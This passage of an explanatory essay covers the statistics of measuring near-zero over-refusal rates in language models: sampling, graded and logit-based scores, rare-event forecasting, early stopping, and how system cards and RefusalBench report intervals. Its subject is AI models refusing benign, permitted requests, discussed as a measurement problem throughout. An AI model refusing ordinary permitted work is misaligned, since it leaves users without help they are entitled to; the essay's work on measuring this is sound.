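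Hard prompts also resemble harmful ones, so some of them may deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each generated prompt was safe. They calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would still be harmful. The real share before the vote was below 10%, so the share left in the full set is probably below 1.8%. But a model that refused only those harmful prompts would still have a measurable "over-refusal" rate. The share may be higher in the hard subset, since selecting prompts that models refuse tends to select harmful ones too. When a score is near zero, an evaluator should read the refused prompts as well as the responses.

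Selecting prompts because a model refused them also makes the measured refusal rate too high if those same refusals count toward the final score. A model that refuses a prompt half the time may have refused it during selection by chance. Jordan built a set of 60 opinion questions, each of which Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. To avoid this error, Jordan then ran all of them again and scored only the new responses.

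Writing such questions is easier with examples of what the model refuses. When Jordan gave a language model a description of the questions wanted, 10% of its questions passed the selection. When Jordan instead gave it lists of questions that Opus 5 had declined and questions that Opus 5 had answered, 70% passed.

Changing the framing of existing prompts can have a similar effect. Weidener and colleagues ran biology prompts under a baseline framing and four alternatives, collecting 180 responses from each model under each framing. At baseline, DeepSeek R1 refused none, and Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused one each. Under one alternative framing, the three models refused 31%, 36% and 87% respectively. Under another, DeepSeek refused 15% and the other two refused none. The way an evaluator makes a test harder therefore affects which models it can separate.

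### Recovering a rate for ordinary use

Stratified sampling can produce more refusals without giving up the rate for ordinary use, provided that the prompts come from real traffic. The evaluator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples more heavily from those where refusals are likely. Weighting each stratum's refusal rate by its share of the traffic, W, then gives the overall rate:

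p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …

Suppose 2% of a service's prompts touch on sensitive subjects. An evaluator draws 1,000 prompts from that 2% and 1,000 from the rest, and the model refuses 50 of the sensitive prompts and none of the others. The raw refusal rate of 2.5% is too high for the service as a whole because half the sampled prompts are sensitive. Reweighting the two groups to match their shares of the service's prompts gives a rate of 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0%, or 0.1%.

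Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the stratum with no refusals. The sensitive prompts have a Wilson interval of 3.8% to 6.5%, which adds between 0.08 and 0.13 percentage points to the overall rate. For the other prompts, none of which were refused, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, so they could add as much as 0.29 points. A simple random sample of 2,000 prompts would produce about two refusals, with an upper limit of 0.36%, so this equal split hasn't lowered the upper limit.

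A better split takes prompts from each stratum in proportion to its share of the traffic times the standard deviation of a single response, W√(p(1 − p)). If the true refusal rates are 5% for sensitive prompts and 0.01% for the rest, about 31% of the prompts should be sensitive. The variance of the overall rate is then 5.5 times lower than with a simple random sample of the same size. The evaluator has to guess the rates in advance, and the gain shrinks if refusals are more common in the large stratum than expected.

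Readers can also reweight published results. Anthropic's baseline refusal rate of 0.68% for Opus 4.6 gives the seven languages equal weight. The rate was 0.37% in English and 1.06% in Hindi, so a service that receives nine English prompts for every Hindi one would expect a rate of 0.9 × 0.37% + 0.1 × 1.06%, or 0.44%, on similar subjects. Readers cannot do this for XSTest because nobody knows what share of real traffic each of its ten prompt types represents.

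### Scores finer than yes or no

Two models with similar refusal counts may differ in how often they hedge or give only partial answers. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" for this reason. The simplest graded score counts a full refusal as 1, a partial refusal as ½ and an answer as 0.

Scoring partial refusals can reveal a difference that is unclear from full refusals alone. In Röttger and colleagues' 2023 results on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, GPT-4 gave 16 full and 5 partial refusals, while Mistral-7B-Instruct with an added safety instruction gave 24 full and 23 partial refusals. Counting only full refusals, the difference is 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 7.9. Counting each partial refusal as half a refusal, the difference is 6.8 points, with an interval of 1.8 to 11.8, which excludes zero.

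The weight of ½ is arbitrary, and a different weight gives a different gap, so evaluators need to choose the weight in advance and publish the separate counts. Grading also helps little when partial refusals are rare, as they were for the same Mistral model without its safety instruction.

An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's output can compute a continuous score. Before choosing each token (a word or word fragment), a language model assigns every possible token a number, called a logit, that determines its probability. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) computes a refusal margin from the logits at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The margin is the difference between the highest logit in one set of tokens and the highest in another. The paper uses it to find which parts of a network control refusal, but an evaluator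 could compare models on a similar quantity.

Measuring a model's probability of refusing each prompt, instead of counting refusals, helps near zero because a prompt with no observed refusal still provides information. Two models may both answer a prompt even though one has a 2% chance of refusing it and the other has a one-in-a-million chance. If the measured probabilities are accurate, averaging them over the prompts is equivalent to running each prompt an unlimited number of times, so the only uncertainty left comes from the choice of prompts.

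The first token does not always show whether a response is a refusal, because a model can begin with "I'm sorry" and then help, or write a paragraph before declining. Models that reason at length before answering are even harder to score this way. Logits from different models aren't on a common scale, and many providers don't publish them. A change in the margin may also have no effect on users. For example, hardly anyone will notice if a model's chance of refusing a prompt rises from one in a billion to one in a million.

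### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to observe

Small probabilities can also help predict behavior at a much larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such predictions using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They tested the method on harmful answers and misaligned choices, but in principle it applies to any response a judge can label, including refusals.

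The evaluator first estimates p, the probability of the behaviour, for each prompt in a small set, and converts it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls along an almost straight line once ψ is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, if Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, then

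−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are positive constants from the fit. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a refusal probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The logarithm has halved, from −4 to −2 in base 10. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 10%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 32%. The evaluator would predict that a large service contains prompts that the model often refuses, though none in the small set was likely to be refused.

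Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024 and earlier. For 19 dangerous substances, they generated 100,000 prompts asking how to make each one, and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

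Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues instead estimated each probability from at least 100 responses. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

These results are good given that the small set doesn't contain the events being forecast, but the method makes strong assumptions. The future prompts have to come from the same population as the tested ones, and the ten highest scores have to lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. With only ten points, the fit varies a lot between prompt sets. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

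This method has two further limits for over-refusal. First, if the model answers every prompt every time, all the estimated refusal probabilities are zero, so ln p is undefined and there is no line to fit. Second, the forecasts concern the worst prompts, which suits dangerous behaviour, where one failure may be enough to do harm, but the over-refusal rate is an average over all prompts.

Importance sampling, a related method, can supply the small probabilities that the forecast needs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the rare behaviour more often. They then weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy, which corrects for the alteration on average. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities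 of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no examples of the behaviour.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use in predicting the probability for another.

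### Stopping early

Evaluators can use fewer prompts by checking results as they come in, but only if the statistical analysis accounts for those checks. Suppose an evaluator plans to show that a refusal rate is below 1% with 299 prompts and no refusals. The model refuses one, so the evaluator extends the set to 473 prompts, where one refusal is acceptable. If the true rate is 1%, each rule alone wrongly passes the model at most 5% of the time. Using both in turn raises this to 7.6%, because the model gets a second chance. Extending again to 628 prompts, with two refusals allowed, raises it to 9.3%.

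An ordinary 95% interval is calculated as if the number of prompts didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who stops when the result looks good is more likely to stop after a lucky run, so the intervals miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Repeated testing also produces false differences between models. If two models have the same refusal rate, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches finds a difference at least once about 14% of the time in large samples.

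Stopping when the result looks bad biases the estimated refusal rate upward. If an evaluator runs prompts until the first refusal and then reports refusals divided by prompts run, the reported rate for a model with a true rate of 1% will average 4.7%. Stopping at the first refusal is harmless if the plan was to pass the model only if it refused nothing, because more prompts couldn't change the verdict. In that case, the evaluator should report the verdict and not the rate.

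One solution is to decide in advance when to check the results and divide the 5% chance of wrongly passing a model between those checks. With two checks at 2.5% each, the evaluator passes the model after 368 prompts if it has refused none. Otherwise, the evaluator continues to 555 prompts and passes the model if it has refused at most one. The chance of wrongly passing a model with a true refusal rate of 1% then stays below 5%. A model with no refusals needs 69 more prompts to pass than under the 299-prompt plan, but a single refusal no longer ends the evaluation.

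In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that lets an evaluator check the results after every response. The evaluator chooses an acceptable refusal rate and an unacceptable one, such as 0.1% and 1%, and tracks how many times more probable the results are under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one. Each refusal multiplies this ratio by 0.01/0.001, or 10, and each answer multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The model passes when the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails when it reaches 19, which keeps each kind of error to about 5%. A model that never refuses passes after 326 prompts, and a model that refuses twice within the first 185 prompts fails.

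A confidence sequence gives an interval for the true rate after every response, whereas Wald's test only chooses between the two named rates. There is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true rate, so the evaluator can stop at any time for any reason. One simple version computes the probability of the results at every rate from 0 to 100%, averages those probabilities, and excludes any rate at which the results are less than one-twentieth as probable as the average. After 299 prompts without a refusal, its upper limit is 2.9%, compared with 1% for an evaluator who fixed the number of prompts in advance.

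## How are near-zero refusal rates reported, and how should they be?

Anthropic publishes its models' over-refusal rates in system cards, as percentages with the best rate in bold. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives rates for five Claude models, each with a ± figure. The API column shows rates for the service developers use, with no system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation), while the claude.ai column shows rates with the system prompt Anthropic adds on its consumer site.

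| Model | API, no system prompt (%) | claude.ai (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | **0.01** ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | not offered |
| Opus 5 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | **0.47** ± 0.08 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 1.54 ± 0.10 |

Neither the caption nor the text around the table gives the number of prompts, the number of refusals or the meaning of the ±. Readers can infer some of this from the numbers in the table.

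### What the ± figures imply

Suppose the ± is 1.96 standard errors, which is half the width of a 95% Wald interval. Rearranging the Wald formula then gives the number of responses, where h is the ± figure:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

For Opus 5 on the API, this is 3.84 × 0.0009 × 0.9991/0.0002², or about 86,000 responses. The same calculation gives 84,000 for Opus 4.8 and 90,000 for Sonnet 5. These estimates are rough because a published ±0.02 could be rounded from anything between 0.015 and 0.025. Opus 5's entry alone would fit any number from about 52,000 to 162,000. The total also counts every translation as a separate response. For example, 6,000 benign prompts in seven languages, run with and without the model's "thinking" mode, would produce 84,000 responses, but other combinations would fit too.

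The card's table of harmful prompts supports the idea that the ± depends on the number of responses. Its figures imply 53,000 to 56,000 responses for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, but 26,000 to 27,000 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic pools results with thinking on and off for models that offer both, and uses only thinking results for models that always think. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably always think, which would explain why they have about half as many responses. Their benign rates would then come from about 43,000 responses each.

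This pattern would appear whether the ± is 1.96 standard errors or one. If it is one, the implied number of responses falls from 86,000 to about 22,000. Some entries don't fit a plain Wald interval. On claude.ai, Fable 5's over-refusal rate for child-safety prompts is 0.12% (± 0.15%), a range that extends below zero. Near zero, a Wald half-width for k refusals is about 1.96/√k times the rate, or 1.39 times for two refusals and 1.13 times for three. The published half-width is between 1.16 and 1.35 times the rate after allowing for rounding, so no whole number of refusals fits. Half the width of a Wilson interval could produce this ratio, as could a clustered standard error if Fable 5 refused the same prompt in two languages.

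Anthropic's older *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) is even harder to interpret. It gives a rate of 0.01% (± 0.07%) for Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking. Even with a single refusal, a Wald half-width can't exceed 1.96 times the rate, with or without clustering, so Anthropic must have used some other formula in that card. Each card should have included a sentence stating how its interval was calculated.

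### Which rankings survive

The table below uses 86,000 responses for each of the three models with both thinking settings and 43,000 for each of the other two. The refusal counts are the whole numbers that give rates closest to the published API rates.

| Model | Implied refusals | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4 in 43,000 | 0.004% to 0.024% |
| Mythos 5 | 13 in 43,000 | 0.018% to 0.052% |
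| Opus 5 | 77 in 86,000 | 0.07% to 0.11% |
| Opus 4.8 | 301 in 86,000 | 0.31% to 0.39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 507 in 86,000 | 0.54% to 0.64% |

Nine of the ten pairs have intervals that don't overlap. The exception is Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two best models, and whether they differ depends on digits that the card rounds away. With 4 refusals against 13, a test of equal rates gives a p-value of 0.049. But in 43,000 prompts, a published rate of 0.01% could mean 3 to 6 refusals and 0.03% could mean 11 to 15, so the p-value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.33.

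The other rankings depend on how much the translations repeat each other. In the worst case, the model reacts to a prompt the same way in every language and setting, so the set counts as only about 6,000 independent prompts. Opus 5's interval then widens to 0.04% to 0.20% and overlaps those of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The intervals for Opus 4.8 (0.23% to 0.53%) and Sonnet 5 (0.43% to 0.82%) overlap each other but not Opus 5's. So even on this pessimistic assumption, the card shows that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 refuse more of these prompts than the other three models. If the ± already accounts for the repetition, the narrower intervals in the table are more accurate.

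The evidence for the claude.ai ranking is much weaker. Anthropic describes Opus 5's performance as the strongest among the models in the table, where its 0.47% rate is in bold. That rate is 0.08 percentage points below Opus 4.8's, and combining the two ± figures gives an interval of about −0.02 to 0.18 points for the difference. The gap to Fable 5 is only 0.02 points. Sonnet 5 clearly refuses more than the rest, but the results don't establish a ranking among Opus 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

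The LessWrong review *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* calls Opus 4.5's over-refusal rate of 0.23% "importantly worse" than Sonnet 4.5's 0.05%. If each rate came from 10,000 independent responses, the counts would be 23 and 5, which is strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.0009). If each came from 2,000, the counts would be about 5 and 1, which is weak evidence (p = 0.22).

Comparing rates from different cards is even riskier. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.23% in its own card but 0.83% in the card for Opus 4.6. The later card also gives an English-only rate of 0.22%, so the difference probably comes from the languages tested. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that older models' results vary between cards because of routine updates to the evaluations. Anyone tracking refusals over time therefore needs the version of the prompt set as well as the rate.

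### Zeros without a limit

On benign child-safety prompts sent through the API, the Opus 5 card reports 0.00% for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no ±. Omitting the ± is better than printing the Wald formula's ± 0.00%, but it makes the least certain entries in the column look exact. The other models' entries imply about 5,200 responses each across both thinking settings, so the zeros probably come from about 2,600 each. The Wilson upper limit for 0 in 2,600 is 0.15%, the same as the rate the card reports for Opus 5. If Opus 5 refused 8 of 5,200, Fisher's test comparing it with Fable 5 gives a p-value of about 0.06.

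The two decimal places also misleadingly suggest that the test could have detected a rate of 0.01%, but a single refusal in 2,600 responses would have appeared as 0.04%.

Anthropic's shorter summaries vary in how much detail they include. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Opus 5.5 refused none of a set of benign requests about nutrition, body image and eating disorders, but doesn't say how many requests were in the set. The upper limit on the refusal rate would be 3.7% with 100 requests and 0.4% with 1,000.

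The summary for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same page is better. It reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of 300 legitimate requests about elections, that the older Haiku 4.5 refused none, and that the difference is within the margin of error. A reader can work out that 0.33% is one request in 300, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.06% to 1.9%, and that the upper limit for Haiku 4.5 is 1.3%.

Counts are easy to publish, and Anthropic already publishes them elsewhere. Its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model wrote 245 working software exploits in 250 trials. Anthropic also explains that the model had five trials on each of 50 types of crash, so readers know the 250 trials aren't independent.

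### Counts, limits and units

Academic reports tend to do better but still fall short, as RefusalBench shows. Weidener and colleagues use Wilson intervals throughout because many of their rates are close to 0 or 100%. For the should-refuse prompts, they print the numbers of refusals and responses next to each interval. Those counts and intervals are the core of a good report, but a rate near zero needs a few more details.

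A report should give refusals and responses as whole numbers, because readers can calculate everything else from them. Anthropic didn't print the counts for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so readers have to guess whether the p-value was 0.008 or 0.33. Counts also show differences that rounding hides. Weidener and colleagues round benign refusal rates to the nearest per cent on the public RefusalBench leaderboard. GLM-5, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Super each refused once in 235 responses, but they appear as 0%, like the four models in the original study that never refused.

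Researchers should state the interval's method, its confidence level and whether it is one-sided or two-sided. All three affect the upper limit when the rate is near zero, so readers learn little from an unlabelled ±.

When there are no refusals, the report should give the count and an upper limit instead of "0%", for example "0 of 300 (at most 1.3%)". Software can do this automatically. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many documents match a query by checking a sample. If nothing in a sample of n documents matches, the service returns an estimate of zero with an upper limit of 2.303/n or 1%, whichever is larger. The number 2.303 is −ln 0.1, so 2.303/n is the rule of three at 90% confidence instead of 95%.

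Using an upper limit can also change whether a system meets its target. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a rule-based program that screens gene-editing plans for hazards. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but the one-sided 95% upper limit on its refusal rate is 1.03%, which just misses their target of at most 1% and meets only their looser tolerance of 3%. They report the target and the tolerance separately, so readers can see which one the program met.

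Every report should also state what it counted. The 288 plans came from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of a gene. Counting templates instead of plans raises the upper limit from 1.03% to 63.2%, and Ali and colleagues give both figures in their abstract. The true uncertainty about other plans is probably between the two. The verdicts on these 288 are certain, because the program follows fixed rules and would give the same verdicts again.

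RefusalBench's leaderboard reports "n=235" for benign responses, but these are five runs of each of 47 prompts. For a model that refused nothing, the Wilson upper limit is 1.6% if all 235 responses are independent and 7.6% if only the 47 prompts are. The paper describes the design in full, but its printed intervals use 235.

The choice between counting responses and counting prompts matters even when there are a few refusals. In another test of Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran 61 permitted security requests ten times each, and the model assisted in 98.9% of the 610 responses, all but about seven. Those seven could all come from one request that Haiku 5.5 usually declines, or from seven requests that it declined once each. The share of requests with at least one failure is 1.6% in the first case and 11.5% in the second. Publishing both the number of failed responses and the number of affected prompts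 would distinguish these cases.

### Labels and missing responses

A report of a near-zero refusal rate has to define a refusal, because the definition can affect the rate more than anything else. RefusalBench sorts responses into five classes, including direct refusals, indirect refusals and "non-responsive" replies, which are off-topic, cut off or empty. It counts direct refusals and non-responsive replies as refusals in its methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in its results section. On the prompts about dangerous organisms, DeepSeek R1 gave no direct or indirect refusals, but 4.7% of its replies were non-responsive. Its refusal rate is therefore 4.7% by the methods definition and 0.0% by the results definition. A table with a column for each class would let readers choose a definition.

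Researchers should also report the judge's name and version and how people checked it. Judge models can become unavailable quickly. Weidener and colleagues ran the main RefusalBench study in May 2026 with three judges. By 29 May they had lost access to two and had to replace them before scoring newer models. They rightly mark those models with an asterisk on the leaderboard and warn against comparing them closely with the rest.

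When a refusal rate is low, the most useful check is to review responses that the judge did not flag. In RefusalBench, an expert reviewed a tenth of the responses on which the judges disagreed strongly. Nearly all of those disagreements were about the kind of refusal, so the review provides little evidence about refusals the judges missed. Weidener and colleagues also compared their judges with a simple phrase-matching rule on 50 benign prompts, and the two agreed every time. By the rule of three, the true disagreement rate on such prompts could still be as high as 6%, well above the refusal rates in question, which are 0.0% and 0.4%.

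Missing responses need their own column because they can outnumber the refusals. Ali and colleagues asked several language models to judge whether 200 protein sequences were hazardous. DeepSeek-v4-flash gave 135 answers and no refusals, and the other 65 calls returned nothing. Excluding those 65 gives 0 refusals in 135, with a Wilson upper limit of 2.8%. If every missing response were a refusal, the rate would be 32.5%. Both calculations are possible because Ali and colleagues counted refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately.

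Other reports settle the question with a rule. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts blocks by the provider and empty replies as refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) divides the model's own refusals and the provider's blocks by the same total number of attempts, then adds the two rates. The second approach is better near zero because it shows the two rates separately. Weidener and colleagues report that timeouts removed only six of the 13,395 planned responses in RefusalBench. Even six would matter if they all came from one model with no refusals.

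### Comparisons and groups

When two models answered the same prompts, the report should give the number of prompts that each model refused and the other answered. RefusalBench does this for three versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 both refused in 75.0% of responses. Equal totals could hide many opposite changes, but the two versions' majority verdicts over five runs matched on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 refused.

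*Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Beam responded as expected to 97.2% of 144 benign biology prompts, averaged over three attempts at each, while the other models scored between 97.7% and 100%. Beam scored lowest, but the gap to the next model is only about two responses out of 432 (12 refusals against 10). Whether Beam differs from a model that refused nothing cannot be determined from the average, because it depends on how the 12 refusals were spread across prompts. If Beam refused four prompts on all three attempts, the exact paired test gives p = 0.125. If it refused twelve prompts once each, and the test counts a prompt as refused after any refusal, p = 0.0005.

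A table of many models should group those that the test can't separate instead of ranking them. These groups usually overlap. For example, if three models refuse zero, four and eight of 100 prompts, only the first and last have separate intervals. Biologists and agricultural researchers mark overlapping groups with letters, giving a shared letter to any two items that the test can't separate. Here, the model with no refusals would get "a", the one with four "ab" and the one with eight "b". The report should also name the test and the correction for multiple comparisons that produced the letters, since a stricter correction merges groups.

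### The case for a simple leaderboard

Simple leaderboards are defensible, because most readers want to choose a model and few will study a table of intervals. The observed rate is also the best single guess from the data, even when the difference between two models isn't significant. If the models cost the same and are equally capable, choosing the one with fewer refusals is sensible. At worst, the choice makes no difference or is slightly wrong.

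This argument works only when the models are otherwise equal. A buyer may pay more or accept a weaker model to get the one ranked first, in which case the strength of the evidence matters. On 100 prompts, a model with a true refusal rate of 0.5% would refuse fewer prompts than one with a true rate of 1% in only 47% of evaluations. They would tie in 35%, and the model with the higher true rate would refuse fewer in 18%.

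Ranking models also encourages developers to test repeatedly. If a developer tests five nearly identical versions of a model on 100 prompts, and each version has a true refusal rate of 1%, there is a 90% chance that at least one scores zero. The developer could then publish only that version and take the top spot on the leaderboard.

A single refusal can change a model's rank on the RefusalBench leaderboard, which orders 22 models by Youden's J, the refusal rate on should-refuse prompts minus the rate on benign ones. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B are 20th and 21st, and Mistral Large 3 is last. Each refused in one of 75 responses to the should-refuse prompts. Mistral ranks below the other two because it also refused in one of 235 responses to benign prompts. The leaderboard shows Wilson intervals only when readers move the cursor over a bar.

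A leaderboard can stay simple without implying an order the data don't support. It should show each model's refusal count with an interval for the rate, and group models instead of ranking them individually. A buyer can still choose from the best group by price or speed.

### A results table rewritten

This is how eight of the models appear on the RefusalBench leaderboard:

| Rank | Model | Benign refusals | Youden's J |
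|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4.20 | 3% | +0.97 |
| 4 | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0% | +0.89 |
| 5 | GLM-5 | 0% | +0.73 |
| 12 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0% | +0.45 |
| 16 | DeepSeek R1 | 0% | +0.14 |
| 20 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | +0.01 |
| 21 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | +0.01 |
| 22 | Mistral Large 3 | 0% | +0.01 |

The version below uses the same study's published counts and rates. Each prompt ran five times, so the Wilson intervals cautiously use the number of prompts as the sample size (47 benign and 15 should-refuse) rather than counting every run. Models that share a letter have overlapping intervals on the should-refuse prompts.

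| Model | Benign responses refused, of 235 | Benign prompts refused at least once, of 47 | 95% interval for those prompts | Should-refuse responses refused, of 75 | 95% interval | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 7 | 2 to 7 | 1% to 28% | 75 | 80% to 100% | a |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1 | 1 | 0.4% to 11% | 67 | 65% to 97% | ab |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4% to 11% | 55 | 48% to 89% | ab |
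| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | at most 7.6% | 34 | 24% to 69% | bc |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4% to 11% | 11 | 4% to 39% | cd |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | at most 7.6% | 1 | 0.1% to 22% | d |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | at most 7.6% | 1 | 0.1% to 22% | d |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4% to 11% | 1 | 0.1% to 22% | d |

*Notes: May 2026 prompts, temperature 0.7. Benign refusals are direct or indirect, by majority vote of three judge models (two for Nemotron). A phrase-matching rule labelled the should-refuse responses, and empty or blocked replies there count as refusals. Timeouts removed six responses from the whole study, so a few benign totals may be slightly below 235. Groups use no correction for multiple comparisons.*

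On the benign prompts, all eight intervals overlap, so the column has no letters. The paper gives only the total for Grok's seven refusals, which could come from as few as two prompts, so its interval covers every possibility. The should-refuse column does separate some models. Nemotron refuses most dangerous requests while Llama answers nearly all of them, although both appear as 0% in the original benign column. Paired tests on the responses Weidener and colleagues released might split the groups further.
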